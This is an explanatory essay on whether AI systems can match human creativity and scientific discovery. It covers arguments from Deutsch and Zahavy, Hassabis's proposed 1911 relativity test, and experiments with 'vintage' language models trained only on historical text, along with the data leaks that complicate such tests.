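In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch wrote that people make their guesses by rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas, with the intention of improving on them. But he denies that this process is mechanical, or that the improvement comes from the data. In an interview with Sana Labs, he rejected what Popper called the "bucket theory" of the mind, in which one person pours knowledge into another. He argued that learners have to use other people's behaviour as clues to guess what they mean, so we all end up with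 slightly different versions of our native language. If he is right, even Ferguson's first operation, copying, takes creativity, so the remix thesis relies on some of the creativity it is supposed to explain.

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch about an imaginary GPT-8 that had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it chose and solved the problem. Deutsch said he thought this would convince him that it was generally intelligent. But The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they would test software. He thinks human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He doesn't seem to have revised this position since.

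Someone can therefore believe that nothing in human creativity is beyond machines while rejecting the idea that creativity is only remixing.

### Three different claims

People on both sides often run together three claims:

- *Possible machines*: some machine that could exist would match human creativity.
- *Trained models*: a model that learned from past human work could match it.
- *Current systems*: today's AI already matches it.

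Today's systems learned from past work, so if they match human creativity, then it is possible for a machine to match it, and possible for a machine to do so by learning from past work. Both of those claims could be true even if today's systems fall short. The argument from computability supports only the claim about possible machines, which is the one Deutsch accepts. Showing that a chatbot's jokes are bad casts doubt only on the claim about current systems.

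In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) denies the claim about trained models, at least for models that learn mainly from text. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and *abduction* guesses at an explanation for something puzzling. He argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity, his theory of gravity, by induction, and that nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. In Zahavy's view, Einstein had to "jump" to those assumptions by abduction, and a language model can't do that.

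According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he accepts that language models can pick the best explanation from a known list, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. He also thinks they could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. In his view, though, they have no way to invent a cause that nobody has yet described. He suggests that models that simulate the physical world could help.

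*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) is more cautious about what the jump requires. Einstein's key idea was that inertial mass (how hard an object is to push) and gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it) are the same. The paper suggests that someone might see such a connection in a diagram, without any physical interaction. It adds that nobody has established what a system needs to succeed at abduction. If that is right, it is too early to call language models structurally incapable of abduction.

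*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches the same problem through probability. It first uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how much lies outside it. If a reader has read 1,000 statements, counting repeats, and 200 of them appeared only once, the chance that the next one will be new is about 200/1,000, or 20%.

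The next question is whether a model can tell new truths from new falsehoods. An earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala assumed, roughly, that the data give no clue about which new statements are true, which would make discovery impossible for any learning method. The paper replaces this assumption with a "frontier" of conjectures that the data make more likely than noise but don't settle. This makes discovery possible, but not without mistakes. If each conjecture on the frontier has a 10% chance of being true, a model that states them all will produce about nine falsehoods for every discovery, so someone or something still has to check them.

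### Training a model on the past

The claim about trained models is hard to test because the answer may be in a model's training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a way round this in February 2026, which was to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would count success as artificial general intelligence. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an earlier interview in which he asked much the same question about relativity, and also whether a system that plays Go could have invented the game.

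The choice of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that nobody in a sealed lift could tell gravity from acceleration. He had also predicted that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). So the model would start with much of what Zahavy calls the jump. It would still have a lot to work out, since the finished theory needed new mathematics and roughly doubled the predicted bending.

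In another way the test is very hard. Thousands of physicists had access to the same literature in 1911 and hardly any came close to general relativity, so a model that failed would be in the same position as almost all of them.

Researchers have built several models trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call them "vintage" models in *Introducing talkie* and credit the phrase to Owain Evans. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested some of these models on multiple-choice science questions from school exams, where guessing would score about 25%.

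| Model | Latest text | Weights (billions) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.22 | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% |

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models of Polish from before 1918, also lists Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

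Some questions are unfair to a model trained on old text because they are anachronistic. When Levine and colleagues removed these from their tests, the gap between talkie and a modern model of the same design shrank by about half. Old text is also scarce, and scanning software makes many mistakes in it. In their experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. These models are much weaker than current ones, so their failures are little evidence of what a stronger model could do with the same knowledge.

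### What the vintage models have shown

None of them has made a major discovery. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes an attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He took a model trained on text from before 1900 and gave it physical observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets. But it usually failed, and mostly imitated the language of old physics.

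Even the good answer is hard to interpret, because a model could have applied older ideas to the question without seeing why the photoelectric effect needed them. Newton had thought that light consists of particles, and in the 1890s George Stokes suggested that X-rays are irregular pulses. Einstein also specified how much energy each packet carries, which made his proposal testable.

Talkie did a little better at writing Python, a programming language that its training text couldn't have covered because it dates from 1991. Levine and colleagues showed it example programs and asked it to write new ones. In one case, it saw a program that encoded a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples, but larger vintage models did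 better than smaller ones.

*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether AI models could make a much smaller discovery, the number zero. The models were about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and were tested on simple arithmetic. None could extend its arithmetic to zero without help, but they improved a lot after tens or hundreds of examples. Models first trained on ordinary language needed about half as many examples, so language helped them learn the idea but wasn't enough for them to discover it.

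The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues tested whether a model could make a discovery from data instead of text. According to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), they gave it many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different wrong law for each system. Zahavy would expect this, though one model's failure doesn't show that others must fail.

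### Leaks and hints

A success would be hard to trust as well. Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. Old books can carry modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Modern scanning software can insert facts that weren't on the page. A model can learn about curved spacetime from only a few such passages, and a researcher searching hundreds of billions of tokens could easily miss them.

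Modern influences can also leak in when developers teach a vintage model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing answers to contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a few common words such as "the". But Claude wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, and people then checked those questions for modern knowledge.

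Prompts can reveal just as much. Hla also gave his model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift, which contains one of the main ideas the model was supposed to discover. Asking about the photoelectric effect is also a hint, since physicists in 1900 had many puzzles and we pick that one because we know it mattered. If researchers generate hundreds of answers and look for the best, they may also recognise Einstein's ideas in a vague sentence that no physicist in 1900 would have noticed.

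A fairer test could start with discoveries that several people made independently, such as the result that Church and Turing both reached in 1936, since these didn't depend on a single person. Someone who doesn't know the answer could write the prompts. Researchers could count every response, including the bad ones, and let the model request the results of any experiment that was feasible at the time of the discovery.

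*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also suggests testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Researchers can invent a new law for each test, so no earlier text can reveal it. The paper adds that if AI succeeded in these worlds but still found no new theory in real physics, part of the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test.

New results avoid leaks in the same way. No misdated book could have contained OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, because nobody had found one before. According to 科技日报, Mullainathan calls it a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, though he thinks it still combined ideas from the existing literature. The counterexample is better evidence for the claim about trained models than anything a vintage model has produced. But the model that found it was also trained further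 with rewards for correct answers, so the result doesn't show what learning from past work can achieve alone.
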